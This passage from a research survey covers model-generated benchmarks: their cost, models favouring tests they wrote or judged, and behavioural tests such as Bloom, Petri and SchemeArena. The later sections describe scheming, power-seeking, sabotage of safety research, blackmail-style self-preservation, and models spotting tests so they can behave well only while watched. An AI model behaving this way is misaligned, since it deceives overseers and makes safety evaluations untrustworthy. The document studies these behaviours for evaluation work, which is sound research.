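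The four strongest models produced an acceptable question for all 44 areas within five attempts. GPT-3.5 did so for only eight, so rejecting bad items is not enough to make a weak generator usable. The resulting ranking of the eight models agreed well with their ranking on AIME 2025, a human-written mathematics competition (Spearman correlation 0.85).

The models were also better at finding errors than at avoiding them. With GPT-5.4 as the reference for correctness, they judged other models' answers correctly 88% to 96% of the time, while their own answers were correct 16% to 99% of the time. An answer could survive criticism and still be wrong, since 4% of the pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other.

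### Writing is cheap and checking is expensive

Pombal and colleagues spent $5 on 500 chat items, or one cent each. With GPT-4o mini, BenchMaker costs about half a cent per item with all its checks, compared with 0.2 cents for a plain request, and takes about 0.4 minutes per item. A more expensive generator doesn't necessarily produce a better test. In mathematics, GPT-4o cost 8.2 cents per item, but its test correlated with MATH at 0.933, practically the same as GPT-4o mini's 0.931.

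AutoBencher costs about $15 per run to propose topics and write items. Testing 17 systems during topic selection and on the final set adds about $45 in fees, plus some computing time.

Human checking costs far more than generation. If a specialist earns $50 an hour, checking 500 items at the pace in the study by Islam and colleagues would take 200 hours and cost $10,000. BenchMaker can write that many items for $2.50.

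Checking only disputed claims helps, but it still takes money and human time. Marro and colleagues settled 186 claims using about $3,300 of model use and 90 hours of human work, or roughly half an hour of work per claim. At $50 an hour, the human work would cost $4,500.

Model judges cost less than human reviewers but miss many faulty items. In the review of 80 BenchMaker items, people found six faulty ones. A model judge flagged only three of those six, plus two items that people had accepted.

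Because new items are easy to generate, a test writer can also discard every item on which the checks disagree and generate replacements. This makes the stored answers more accurate, but it also makes the test easier, because it removes hard items that the generator answers inconsistently. Discarding suits a test that only has to separate weak systems from strong ones. In a test of the best systems, the doubtful items may be the ones most worth having a specialist check.

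Human checking takes less time if a specialist starts with the items that the best system gets wrong. If the system scores 90% on 500 items, the specialist has 50 to read, which takes 20 hours instead of 200. This finds the errors that lower the best system's score, but misses those where the system gives the same wrong answer as the generator. To look for these, the specialist can also check a random sample of the other 450. If a sample of 60 contains no faults, the rule of three puts the fault rate among the rest below about 5%.

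## Does a generated test favour the model that wrote it?

When a stored answer is wrong, the model that generated it is the system most likely to make the same mistake. This is one source of *self-bias*, the advantage a model gains on a test that it wrote, judged or both. In one study, self-bias was large enough to change which model came first, and attribute-based prompting didn't prevent it. The bias was generally larger when the model also judged the replies, and in languages with little text for models to learn from.

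### Three models that each ranked themselves first

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, using the translation meta-prompt from Pombal and colleagues. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote each set also scored its translations. The researchers ranked the translations of each text by score, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks.

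| System ranked | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

They define self-bias as

rank on the model's own test − average rank on the other models' tests.

For Gemini this is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2 = −0.261. A negative value means the model does better on its own test than on the others. The same calculation gives −0.294 for GPT-4.1 and −0.550 for Claude.

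Each model came first on the test it wrote, so the ranking depends on which model wrote the test. If we exclude each model's result on its own test, the remaining results give a consistent order, with Gemini first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude third. Two of these gaps are small, but Claude's rise from third place to first on its own test is large. Each test favoured the model that wrote it in every language, except Gemini's test in Kurdish.

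### Writing the items or judging the replies

Xu and colleagues also measured writing and judging separately. To test writing alone, they had MetricX, a translation-scoring program unrelated to the three models, score the translations. To test judging alone, they had each model judge translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200, an existing translation set.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
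|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judging only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writing and judging | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

They conclude that the bias from writing the items and the bias from judging compound. The bias was larger for all three models when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the items. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, judging alone produced a larger bias than doing both. The comparison is rough because the texts differed, but it suggests that the choice of judge matters more than the choice of generator here too.

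Other research on judges has mixed results. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to score their own summaries higher than other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and with unrelated judges, and found that most of the judges it tested gave extra credit to answers from a related model. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study of 20 judges comparing answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

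Tests of search engines show a small effect. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, compared GPT-4's relevance labels with human ones. GPT-4's labels raised the scores of all kinds of system. Systems built on GPT models gained 0.03 more than traditional ones on one 0-to-1 measure, but on a second measure the extra gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The systems' rankings changed less than their scores.

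### Why attributes didn't prevent it

Xu and colleagues randomly filled the meta-prompt's slots for topic, subtopic, length and style. They measured the texts' similarity with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share. For each text, they averaged its five highest similarity scores with the same model's other texts, and did the same with each other model's texts.

In Bemba, each model's texts were 2 to 6 points more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, even though only the comparison between models included a text on the same topic. In English the difference was smaller, sometimes only 0.1 points.

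Attributes specify a text's topic and tone, but they don't expand the generator's Bemba vocabulary. A text about insurance and a text about football can satisfy two very different configurations and still use the same few phrases, which may be easier to translate for the model that wrote them.

Xu and colleagues found heavy repetition in 22.3% of the texts Gemini generated, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated the same word more than 50 times, then removed the repetition when it translated the text. The researchers suggest that being able to repair its own broken texts helps a generator on the test it wrote.

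The effect seems too small to explain much of the bias. Gemini's translations removed the repetition from 12 of its 89 broken texts, while GPT-4.1's removed it from eight and Claude's from five (counts recalculated from the published percentages). Gemini's lead is therefore at most seven texts in a set of 400. Claude had the largest bias when it both wrote and judged, even though none of its texts had this problem.

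Xu and colleagues also propose that a generator may avoid texts it can't translate, because the meta-prompt asks for a reference translation along with each text. When they asked for the text alone, translation quality fell. On MetricX, where lower is better, the score for Gemini's Bemba texts rose from 2.73 to 8.49. The scores rose much less for the other two generators, from 4.76 to 5.33 for GPT-4.1 and from 3.89 to 4.07 for Claude.

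If avoidance were the main cause, dropping the reference should have reduced the bias. In Bemba, the bias fell slightly for Gemini, from −0.59 to −0.52, but grew from −0.20 to −0.25 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.62 to −0.76 for Claude.

Neither cause explains the bias in judging. When the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias nearly disappeared, ranging from −0.15 to +0.14. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' more varied English. But the bias from judging alone also shrank in this direction, and people wrote the texts used to measure it, so the variety of the models' English can't explain that reduction. The bias may be larger in translation into English because a model that misreads a Bemba sentence when translating it will misread it again when judging, so its own mistake looks correct.

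### Is English chat affected?

Most of the evidence in earlier sections comes from English chat, where models write fluently. Xu and colleagues repeated their experiment with the chat meta-prompt.

| Language of the items | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Gemini and Claude had near-zero bias in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1's bias was about the same in all three languages, so using a widely spoken language doesn't guarantee a fair test.

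The measure also has a weakness, because it uses the other two models' tests as a substitute for the truth. If a model really is better than those tests show, the formula counts its correct high rank on its own test as bias. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), a model's preference for its own work can also be correct when it acts as a judge. On tasks with checkable answers, strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. They made fewer mistakes than weak models, but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

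Three models can't all be the best, so at least some of the bias that Xu and colleagues measured must be real. The size of each model's bias is less certain. The study covers only three models from 2025, and newer models that write better Bemba may behave differently.

### Tests with stored answers

A test with stored answers doesn't need a model as judge, so any self-bias must come from the items. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), who also built BenchMaker, studied this case in *SILENCER*, again using a human-written test for comparison. They define a model's relative score on a test as its score divided by the average score of a group of reference models. A model's self-bias is its relative score on the test it wrote minus its relative score on the human-written test.

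If a model scores 66% on the human-written test and the reference models average 60%, its relative score is 1.10. If it scores 72% on its own test and the reference models again average 60%, its relative score there is 1.20, so its self-bias is 0.10. A positive self-bias means the model has an advantage on its own test.

Seven generators had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The figures for individual models are less reliable. Some models did worse than expected on nearly every generated test, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the human-written questions in training. A statistical check supported this, but it also compares results on human-written and synthetic tests, so it mainly confirms that the two sets of results differ.

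Even if some of the seven generators had memorised the human-written test, the average self-bias would be the same. The generators were also the reference models, so their relative scores on any test average exactly 1.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the source of the advantage in three experiments, each of which isolated one possible cause.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Mathematics | Language understanding |
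|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | The model rewords human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable subjects | The model writes questions, and o3-mini rewords and answers them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Shared mistakes | The model answers human-written questions, and its answers become the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Shared mistakes had by far the largest effect, but this experiment may overstate their role because a generator probably makes more mistakes on human-written questions than on its own questions, which BenchMaker has already checked. In mathematics, the three effects add up to 0.137, more than the total of 0.103.

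The mathematics of shared mistakes is simple. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. If the model also supplies the stored answer in a separate attempt, the chance that the two match is Σ pᵢ(y)². If model j supplies it, the chance is Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). Yuan and colleagues prove that, for T models, the average match with one's own answer exceeds the average over all pairs of models by

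(1/2T²) × Σ [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²,

where the sum covers all pairs of models and all answers. A sum of squares can't be negative, so models match their own answers at least as often on average.

A model with inconsistent answers can do better on another model's test than on its own. Suppose a question has two options, and model A picks the first 90% of the time while model B picks it 60% of the time. When they answer again, A matches its own earlier answer 82% of the time. B matches its own only 52% of the time, but matches A's 58% of the time.

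### Are small models more biased?

Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) found much smaller effects in an earlier study, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*. They had six models generate data for six datasets. The tasks were recognising what a user wants, finding names in a text and rating how similar two sentences are. Their *bias factor* is a model's lead over the average model on data it generated, minus its usual lead on the other models' data. A model that leads by 0.10 on its own data and by 0.03 on the rest has a bias factor of 0.07.

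They conclude that small models, but not large ones, are biased towards the data they generate. The table shows the average bias factors, recalculated from the results for each dataset.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | −0.035 | −0.016 |
| Mixtral 8x7B and 8x22B | 0.062 | 0.016 |

The smaller model is more biased in only one family, Mixtral, and most of that difference comes from a single dataset of tweets. The published average for Llama 3 70B, −0.095, is the sum of its six results. This error makes the larger Llama look far less biased than the smaller one. The data therefore don't support choosing a large generator to avoid self-bias.

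The bias factor does have the advantage of allowing for differences in difficulty. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) had five models write most of a test about wine and compared accuracy on each developer's own questions with accuracy on the rest. Anthropic's models did 9 to 10 points better on their own questions, OpenAI's did about equally well on both, and Google's did 6 to 10 points worse on their own. But Google's questions were harder for every model, so its models' lower scores on them aren't evidence of a disadvantage. Anthropic's questions were easier only for Anthropic's models, which does suggest self-bias, even though the generators had only reworded facts from outside sources.

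A model's greater general ability can also be mistaken for an advantage from having helped write the test. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the families that helped build the test scored 5.88 points higher than the others. Their lead was not reliably larger on the tasks that models had written, so they were probably just stronger models.

### When a related judge agrees better with people

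Pombal and colleagues noticed a different effect when the generator and judge came from the same family. Qwen judges often ranked systems more accurately on items written by Qwen models than on items written by Claude, which was otherwise the best generator. In English, this happened in 11 of the 20 combinations of a Qwen generator with a Qwen judge of 7B or larger, but in only one in ten combinations with judges from other families.

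This result is about how well the whole ranking agrees with human votes, so it differs from self-bias, which is about whether one system ranks too high. Pombal and colleagues suggest that the result occurs because judges follow the required output format more reliably when a related model has written the items.

A generated test can agree well with human rankings overall and still rank the model that wrote it several places too high. With 22 systems, moving one of them up three places changes pairwise accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

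### Filtering for varied texts

If repetitive texts cause self-bias, choosing the least repetitive ones should reduce it. Xu and colleagues tested this with their Bemba and Aymara texts. From each set of 200, they selected the 50 texts least similar to the rest, the 50 most similar and a random 50. When MetricX scored the translations, the least similar texts produced significantly less bias than the most similar ones for all three models.

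But a test writer would normally use unfiltered texts, so the random selection is the fairer comparison. When the models both wrote and judged, filtering changed the bias from −0.342 to −0.250 for Gemini, but only from −0.616 to −0.600 for Claude, and GPT-4.1's bias grew slightly. Filtering also discards three quarters of the texts. It may be worth using to increase variety, but it can't correct a biased judge.

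### Using several generators

In Silencer, a system by Yuan and colleagues, several generators pool their attribute lists, reword one another's questions and compare their answers before choosing which one to store. The system then combines items from all the generators into one test. The table shows the average self-bias as Yuan's team added these methods to BenchMaker.

| Methods in use | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
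|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Pooled attributes, rewording and answer checks | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| The same, with items from several generators | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| The same, with weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Combining the generators' items accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, while pooling the attribute lists had little effect on its own. In mathematics, combining items also raised the correlation with the human-written test from 0.837 to 0.922. AttrPrompt's random attributes didn't prevent self-bias either. Tests made with that method had a self-bias of 0.143 in mathematics, which the full Silencer system reduced to 0.019.

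Dilution explains much of why mixing generators reduces self-bias. If a model gains 0.10 on its own items and nothing on the others, a test with equal shares from three generators leaves it an advantage of about 0.033. The measured value was 0.031, and it fell to 0.008 with seven generators. Adding more items from each generator did not reduce self-bias, which stayed at 0.021 when the test quadrupled in size with equal shares.

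Drawing test items from several models reduces each model's advantage but doesn't remove it when the test also scores systems that wrote no items. With three generators, each keeps a small advantage over those systems, even if none has an advantage over the other two. Related generators also help less than the same number of unrelated ones, because they may share mistakes.

The final step gives more weight to generators whose tests agree with the combined result. This helped a little, but if most generators share a flaw, the one good test may get the lowest weight. With only three generators, the weights reflected actual self-bias much less accurately than with seven. The whole system uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

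### Leaving out a model's own items

If a test has several generators, each model's score can also be corrected by leaving out the items it wrote. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 models on 750 tasks that require external tools. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family, but there were large exceptions. For example, glm-5.1 solved 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest.

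The scoring method may have contributed. A program replays a recorded solution and fails any attempt that takes a route not in the recording. A related model may be more likely to choose the recorded route.

Leaving out each model's own tasks moved glm-5.1 from second place to third and hardly changed the rest of the ranking. The correction requires no new model runs, but systems are no longer scored on exactly the same items, so a family that writes unusually hard items gains from having them removed from its own score. Test writers can check for this by comparing how difficult each family's items are for unrelated models.

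### Choosing an outside judge

For open-ended replies, better test items won't help much if the judge favours its own writing. *CoEval* (2026) therefore uses several judges and excludes any from the same company as the system under test. To check for this bias, it also let GPT-4o mini judge its own replies as part of a panel. Any extra preference was small, favouring GPT-4o mini in one field and counting against it in two. Correcting for it didn't change any ranking.

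It is safest to use a generator and judge that aren't among the models being tested. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each ranked three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B) using their own Bemba chat items, and the three rankings matched. The gaps between the open models were wide, so this was an easy case.

The generator and judge should also come from different developers than the systems under test. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a study of four open model families in which judges never scored their own replies but still favoured other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Using different developers is hard when a test compares all the leading models, because the best judges are among the models being tested. In that case, a test writer can have people compare a sample of replies and check whether the judge ranks its own family higher than the people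 do.

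## Do the same lessons hold for tests of model behaviour?

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it flatters users, deceives them or resists being shut down, whereas most of the tests described so far measure how well it can do something. Variety matters in behavioural tests too, but a varied set of scenarios can still give misleading results, because models may recognise that a scenario is artificial and behave better than usual, and because the measured rate of bad behaviour depends on which scenarios the test contains.

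A behavioural test item often has no single right answer. If a user claims to talk to a pet by telepathy, many replies are acceptable, and a judge has to decide whether the model's reply encourages the delusion. The result is usually the rate of a behaviour, and even a very low rate can matter. A model that deceives the user in one conversation in 10,000 will probably show no deception in a test of 500 items, but it would do so a thousand times a day in a product with ten million daily conversations.

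Items that every system passes are also harder to interpret. If no system lies in a scenario, the systems may all be honest, or the scenario may have given them no reason to lie. Test writers therefore prefer scenarios that give a model a reason to misbehave.

### An early set of model-written questions

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) included about 24,500 multiple-choice questions from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on 16 possible risks, such as a model's desire for power or willingness to cooperate with copies of itself. People wrote about a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest.

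*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024), a later critique, describes the method. The researchers gave an early version of Claude a description of the behaviour and some examples. The model wrote one question at a time, and a separate request determined which answer showed the behaviour. Crowd workers then spot-checked the results.

One test question about power is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help. The answer "Of course, let's start doing that today" counts as power-seeking. The model replies with a single letter, so scoring doesn't need a judge. But the question measures only how a model describes itself, and a model whose answers show no interest in power may still take it when it can.

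### Faults in the questions and an attempt at repair

If human-written and model-written questions measure the same tendency, a model should respond to both similarly. The critique found that the rate at which models chose the answer showing the tendency differed between the two sets by an average of 23 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

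That gap may be largely a scoring error. The critique reports that the answer keys for the model-written questions on power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely inverted, but it doesn't say whether it corrected them before calculating the rates. If it didn't, the 88% should be 12%, and the gap shrinks from 63 points to 13. An inverted key reverses the ranking of systems, so the most cautious one looks the most power-seeking. This is a more serious error than a few wrong answers in the key to a skill test, which lower each system's score by only a few points.

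Other faults are obvious from reading the items. Some questions appeared more than ten times, some had answers but no question, and some answer options included hints such as "PICK THIS". The human-written questions weren't clearly better, though. A model judge gave them an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, and the model-written ones 8.1.

The critique then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate new questions. Each request was for 40 questions and included a random instruction, such as to use a historical setting or present a moral dilemma. This is close to attribute-based prompting. A judge scored the questions, and a program discarded any that scored below 7.

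They also proposed *limit testing*, in which a model must give the most power-seeking answer it can, then the least power-seeking one. If its answer to a question doesn't change, the question may be unclear or mislabelled, or the model may refuse to answer it regardless of its tendencies.

The new questions weren't clearly more varied. By one measure, their embeddings spread 2.9% more widely on average, but by another they spread 1% less evenly. The new questions came within 2 to 3 points of the human-written ones only when the generator also received topics from the human-written set. So part of the original disagreement probably arose because people and models had asked about different situations.

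### How Bloom turns a description into scenarios

Newer tests put a model in a situation and record what it does. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built a free tool for this at Anthropic and describe it in *Bloom*. A researcher supplies a description of one behaviour, some settings and, optionally, example conversations. Models then carry out four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model explains in more detail what the behaviour looks like and why it matters.
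2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the user, the standing instructions for the system under test and any tools it can use.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and invents the results of any tool the system uses. It adapts to the system's replies until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

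The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Because the simulated user adapts, two systems don't normally receive the same messages. This makes item-by-item comparison, which removes some of the error in a fixed test, less effective. Bloom can keep the wording fixed only when each conversation is one message and one reply.

Bloom's diversity setting determines how many scenarios are distinct. With 50 conversations and a diversity of 0.2, Bloom writes ten scenarios and makes four variations of each, giving ten groups of five. These 50 conversations provide less information than 50 separate scenarios would. If results within a group had a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for similar items each group would be equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent items, and the whole set to about 17.

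The variations are instead useful for checking whether a result holds under small changes. Gupta and colleagues found that results were stable for scenarios with very high or very low average scores but could vary for those in between. A low diversity setting is therefore suited to studying a few situations closely, and a high one to estimating how widely a behaviour occurs.

### Bloom's scores and human labels

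Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. According to Anthropic's shorter account, GPT-5 reached 0.47. The comparison favours the two Claude models, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes. With only 40 conversations, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93.

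Agreement with human labels shows that a judge can recognise the behaviour in a conversation, but not that the elicitation rate is right, because nobody knows the true rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore checked whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary Claude models from copies instructed to behave oddly, for example by flattering users or defending the dignity of objects. It did so for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one.

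The model that plays the user can change the results considerably. One of the odd behaviours was growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The copy instructed to do this scored about six points higher for it than the ordinary model when other models played the user, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did.

Rankings are more stable than rates, but they can change too. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when asked to judge neutrally. They measured how consistent the rankings were using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the order never changes and close to 0 when the orders have nothing in common. It was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples and 0.63 when they changed the conversation length, but 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every case.

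### Successors in 2026

Anthropic also made Petri, which explores many behaviours at once, while Bloom measures one in depth. In 2026, Anthropic combined the two and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. In the new version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the researcher chooses what each variation changes. For example, one variation might change a trivial detail and another might add emotional pressure. Five scenarios and two such variations of each make 15 tests. Since every scenario appears with and without the pressure, the researcher can measure its effect.

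Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) use attributes more extensively in *SchemeArena*, a set of 400 scenarios about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its users don't share. They varied the type of harm, the available tools, the long-term goal and the generator. Within the scenarios, they then changed whether the model had a long-term goal, whether it was under pressure, how many hints it received and how closely it was monitored. Giving the model a long-term goal increased scheming the most.

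Some of the tasks in the set may be hard to complete honestly, although the design requires every task to be achievable without scheming. People who reviewed 40 scenarios rated their solvability at only 2.70 out of 4.

Petrova and Burden (2026) combined generated and handwritten scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character*, using Bloom's first two stages for some of the 904. People reviewed every generated scenario. On 50 conversations, the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with human scores, but the judge and the human raters rarely agreed on which faults a reply had (0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). A developer could therefore trust the judge's overall scores more than the faults it identifies.

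### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test of honesty can pass it by being honest only for the duration of the test. Recognition is less of a concern in mathematics tests, because the model still has to solve the problems.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. None of these tests came from Bloom, so the figures don't apply to it directly. However, Gupta and colleagues found that four of the 16 models they tested with Bloom, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4, repeatedly produced statements that they were in a test.

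OpenAI reports that models recognising they are being tested has already affected the results of some behavioural tests, though recognition doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Adding variety won't prevent this if the scenarios all share the same clue that they are tests. Five hundred scenarios can differ in topic, user and style and still look suspicious because each offers a convenient chance to misbehave.

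In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested, the environment (such as an unnatural user or a fake-looking tool result) and the task itself. They built a realistic imitation of Claude Code, a programming tool, and ran ordinary tasks through it. Models could barely tell the resulting conversations from real ones. The best model identified the imitation in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

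But models still recognised the scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, often because the stakes were unusually high. This is harder to fix, because the high stakes are part of the test. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, all from 2025. The models may have had no tendency to sabotage the work, or they may have behaved well because they suspected a test.

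Making scenarios more realistic can also make opportunities to misbehave easier to miss. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added background detail, made these opportunities less obvious and used a program to reject implausible messages. The rate at which Claude models said they were in a test fell by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when the researchers read the conversations, they found that some models had missed the subtler opportunities. A lower rate of misbehaviour after such changes may therefore not mean that a model is safer.

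Human ratings of realism are only a partial check. Petrova and Burden report an average realism of 4.10 out of 5, but this includes ratings for clarity and relevance; the two ratings closest to realism, naturalness and plausibility, averaged 3.91 and 3.86. People may also miss signs that a test is artificial which a model detects. A more direct approach is to reuse parts of the real product. Dish, an add-on for Petri, does this by running tests with a model's actual standing instructions and surrounding software.

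### Why a measured rate isn't a rate in use

Even if a model never recognised a test, its measured rate would depend on the mix of scenarios. If a share wᵢ of the scenarios is of kind i, and the model misbehaves in a share pᵢ of those, then

measured rate = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

The test writer chooses the shares wᵢ, and in real use they may be completely different. Here are two imaginary systems.

| | System A | System B |
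|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves when someone threatens to shut it down | 40% | 20% |
| Misbehaves in ordinary conversations | 1% | 3% |
| Overall rate if half the scenarios contain a threat | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Overall rate if one conversation in 1,000 contains a threat | 1.0% | 3.0% |

System B looks safer in the test, but system A misbehaves less in use. Each result is correct for its own mix of scenarios. Reporting results separately for each kind of scenario avoids the problem, and anyone who knows how common each kind is in real use can then calculate the overall rate of misbehaviour.

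The rates in published tests need the same caution. Claude Opus 4.1 had an elicitation rate of 0.85 for self-preservation in Bloom, but Bloom wrote the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, starting from an example in which a model resorts to blackmail, so the rate doesn't mean that the model resists shutdown in 85% of real cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.00 for encouraging delusions. Even if none of its 300 conversations showed the behaviour, the true rate in scenarios like these could be up to about 1%, by the rule of three. Petri's absolute scores also depend on its mix of scenarios, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary".

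Filtering changes the mix further. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it. Suppose each model schemes in 10% of all scenarios, independently of the others. The filter then keeps 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of them. If a model behaves the same way when it repeats the remaining scenarios, its rate in the filtered set is 0.10/0.34, or 29%, almost three times its original rate. Such a filter is reasonable for studying what causes scheming, but it makes the rates hard to interpret.

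### Estimating rates from real conversations

Williams and colleagues estimate how often a new model will misbehave in use by taking conversations from ordinary use of an earlier model, removing the last reply and having the new model write a new one. A judge then counts the failures. The mix of conversations is therefore realistic, and models suspect a test about as rarely as they do in real use.

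Williams and colleagues tested the method on several GPT-5 releases. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, its estimates were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for cases where the model used web search as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software, not to a change in what users asked.

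Outside researchers usually can't obtain private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on it were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average, but they were much worse for failures linked to tools and longer tasks, which are rare in these older chats.

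The same study offers some support for generated scenarios. It ranked models by how often they misbehaved on WildChat, and the order matched Petri's on 53 of 55 pairs of models. So rankings may hold when the scenarios change, even if the rates can no longer be compared. But Sheahan and Carroll warn that both rankings may mostly reflect common failures, such as invented facts or poor handling of uncertainty. If so, their agreement is weak evidence about the rare, serious behaviour that Petri was designed to find.

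Sampling real conversations is a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. A generated scenario can create the conditions for that failure and show whether a model is capable of it, but not how often those conditions will arise in real use.
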